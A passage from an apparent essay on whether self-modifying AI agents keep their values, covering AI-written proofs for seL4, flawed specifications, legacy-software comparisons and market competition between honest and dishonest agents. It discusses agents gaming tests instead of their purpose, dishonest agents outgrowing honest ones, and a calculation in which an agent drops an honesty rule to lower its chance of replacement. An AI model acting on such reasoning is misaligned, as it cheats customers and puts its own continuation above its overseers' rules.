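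Progress on seL4 has been less dramatic. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the project. The previous best was 27.06%, but on a different set of 340 theorems. People had already proved all 660, and the researchers gave the model the relevant definitions and earlier results. In a new proof, somebody has to discover many of those results first. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of general models struggling too. The models were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which are no longer the newest, and experts had proved the theorem in three steps.

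*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that using AI to prove seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in fees, at $12.60 per goal. If a person-year costs $150,000, the 11 person-years of human work would cost $1.65 million, so AI might save little at those fees. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports much lower average fees of $0.36 and $1.03 per problem on two other sets of problems, for the main phase of its method. At $1.03 each, 70,000 goals would cost about $72,000, though seL4's may be harder to prove.

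When an AI writes a proof, a small separate program checks it, so nobody has to trust the AI. A self-modifying agent could benefit from the same arrangement if it did not modify the checker.

A proof also cannot correct a bad specification. *Benchmarking Crimes* gives the example of a program that sorts numbers. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in rising order and have the same length as the original list. A program that ignores the list and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet that specification. An agent could similarly prove that every bill passes through its honesty check, even if the check used a poor definition of honesty.

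The software that runs a proved program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a proved version of zlib, a program for compressing data. Tests with random inputs found a memory error in the software that ran it. Philipp's agents also produced some defects that the prover could not detect, so other tests or human review had to resolve them.

Proof is least promising for the learned parts of an agent. Tomasik thinks proving updates correct would be extremely difficult for systems that learn in ways people cannot interpret. He suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove anything about it.

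### How an agent differs from old software

An agent would have several advantages over the people who maintain old programs, though each has a limit.

| | People maintaining old software | An agent changing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | They can copy the program, but not everything that depends on it | It can try a change on a copy of itself, but not on a copy of its customers |
| Rollback | It restores the code but does not undo the program's past actions | It restores the old agent, but may discard what the agent has learned since |
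| Tests | They often have few tests and little time to write more | It can run tests constantly, but may learn to satisfy the tests instead of their purpose |
| Speed | A long project can outlast its staff and its plans | It can finish a rewrite quickly, but may also make many more changes |
| Knowledge of purpose | The original authors have often left | It can record the reason for every edit, but nobody recorded reasons for its learned weights |

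Better records might help most with code that the agent writes itself. If the engineer who wrote the water company's instruction to add 100,000 had attached a note about five-dial meters and a test that used one, the next programmer would have understood the instruction. An agent could attach both to every edit with little effort, and reread them before each change. Its scaffold might then never become legacy code in the usual sense. The notes would not explain the agent's weights, though, which probably hold much of its values.

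An agent that understood this might refuse to change itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of a misaligned AI, and aligning an improved version. An AI that recognizes the danger before it can align its successor has a reason to wait. One that can improve itself before it recognizes the danger might go ahead, though Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. For an agent's values to survive, it has to consider a change and reject it, and Salib's argument comes closest to explaining why it would.

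### When a rival replaces the whole agent

An agent that refuses to change keeps its values, but rivals may still replace it. Old software has the same weakness, since a company may keep a bad program until the company itself disappears and the program goes with it. Hanson sees this turnover as healthy. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast page, he says that half the firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were not in it 20 years ago, and that software may need to be replaced in the same way.

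Suppose 100 agents of equal size sell the same service. Ninety-nine have a rule against cheating customers and one does not, and changing any of them is so risky that none ever changes. If the dishonest agent grows 1% faster each month than the rest, it will be as large as the other 99 combined after about 38 years. If it grows 10% faster, that takes four years, and after another four it has 99% of the business, even though no honest agent has dropped its rule.

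Tomasik makes a similar distinction between changes in one agent's goals and changes in how much influence each set of goals has. Christiano had argued that once machines take on their owners' values, each owner's share of wealth and influence might stay constant on average. Tomasik replies that some investments do much better than others, and that wars and revolutions redistribute wealth in ways that are not random. In the example of the 100 agents, the honest agents' share shrinks for a simpler reason, which is that the rule slows their growth.

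If Hanson is right about rot, resistance to change could even hasten the loss. An agent that cannot change its architecture will do badly when conditions change, and a newer one will take its customers. This threat also gives the old agent a stronger reason to drop the rule. Suppose the agent would lose the equivalent of 10,000 days of work if it were replaced, and dropping the rule would lower the chance of replacement by five percentage points. That adds 500 days to the expected saving from dropping the rule, which could outweigh a risk that was previously a good reason to keep it.

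However, replacement does not always remove old features, even where competition is strong, because new competitors may contain old parts. The start-ups in Lemire's example build on Linux and Apache, so the old code survives when one company replaces another. Similarly, if many AI companies built their agents on the same language model, a value that was hard to remove from the model's weights could survive the failure of any one company, because its successor would start with the same weights. Hanson's ems would inherit values even more directly, since a fresh copy of a human scan, with that person's original values, would replace each worn-out em.

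Competition could still affect which model or scan companies use. If one model produced honest agents and another produced agents that earned more by cheating, companies could switch models without editing either one. The honest model's values would be safe from competition only if switching were expensive, or if every model good enough to compete had similar values.
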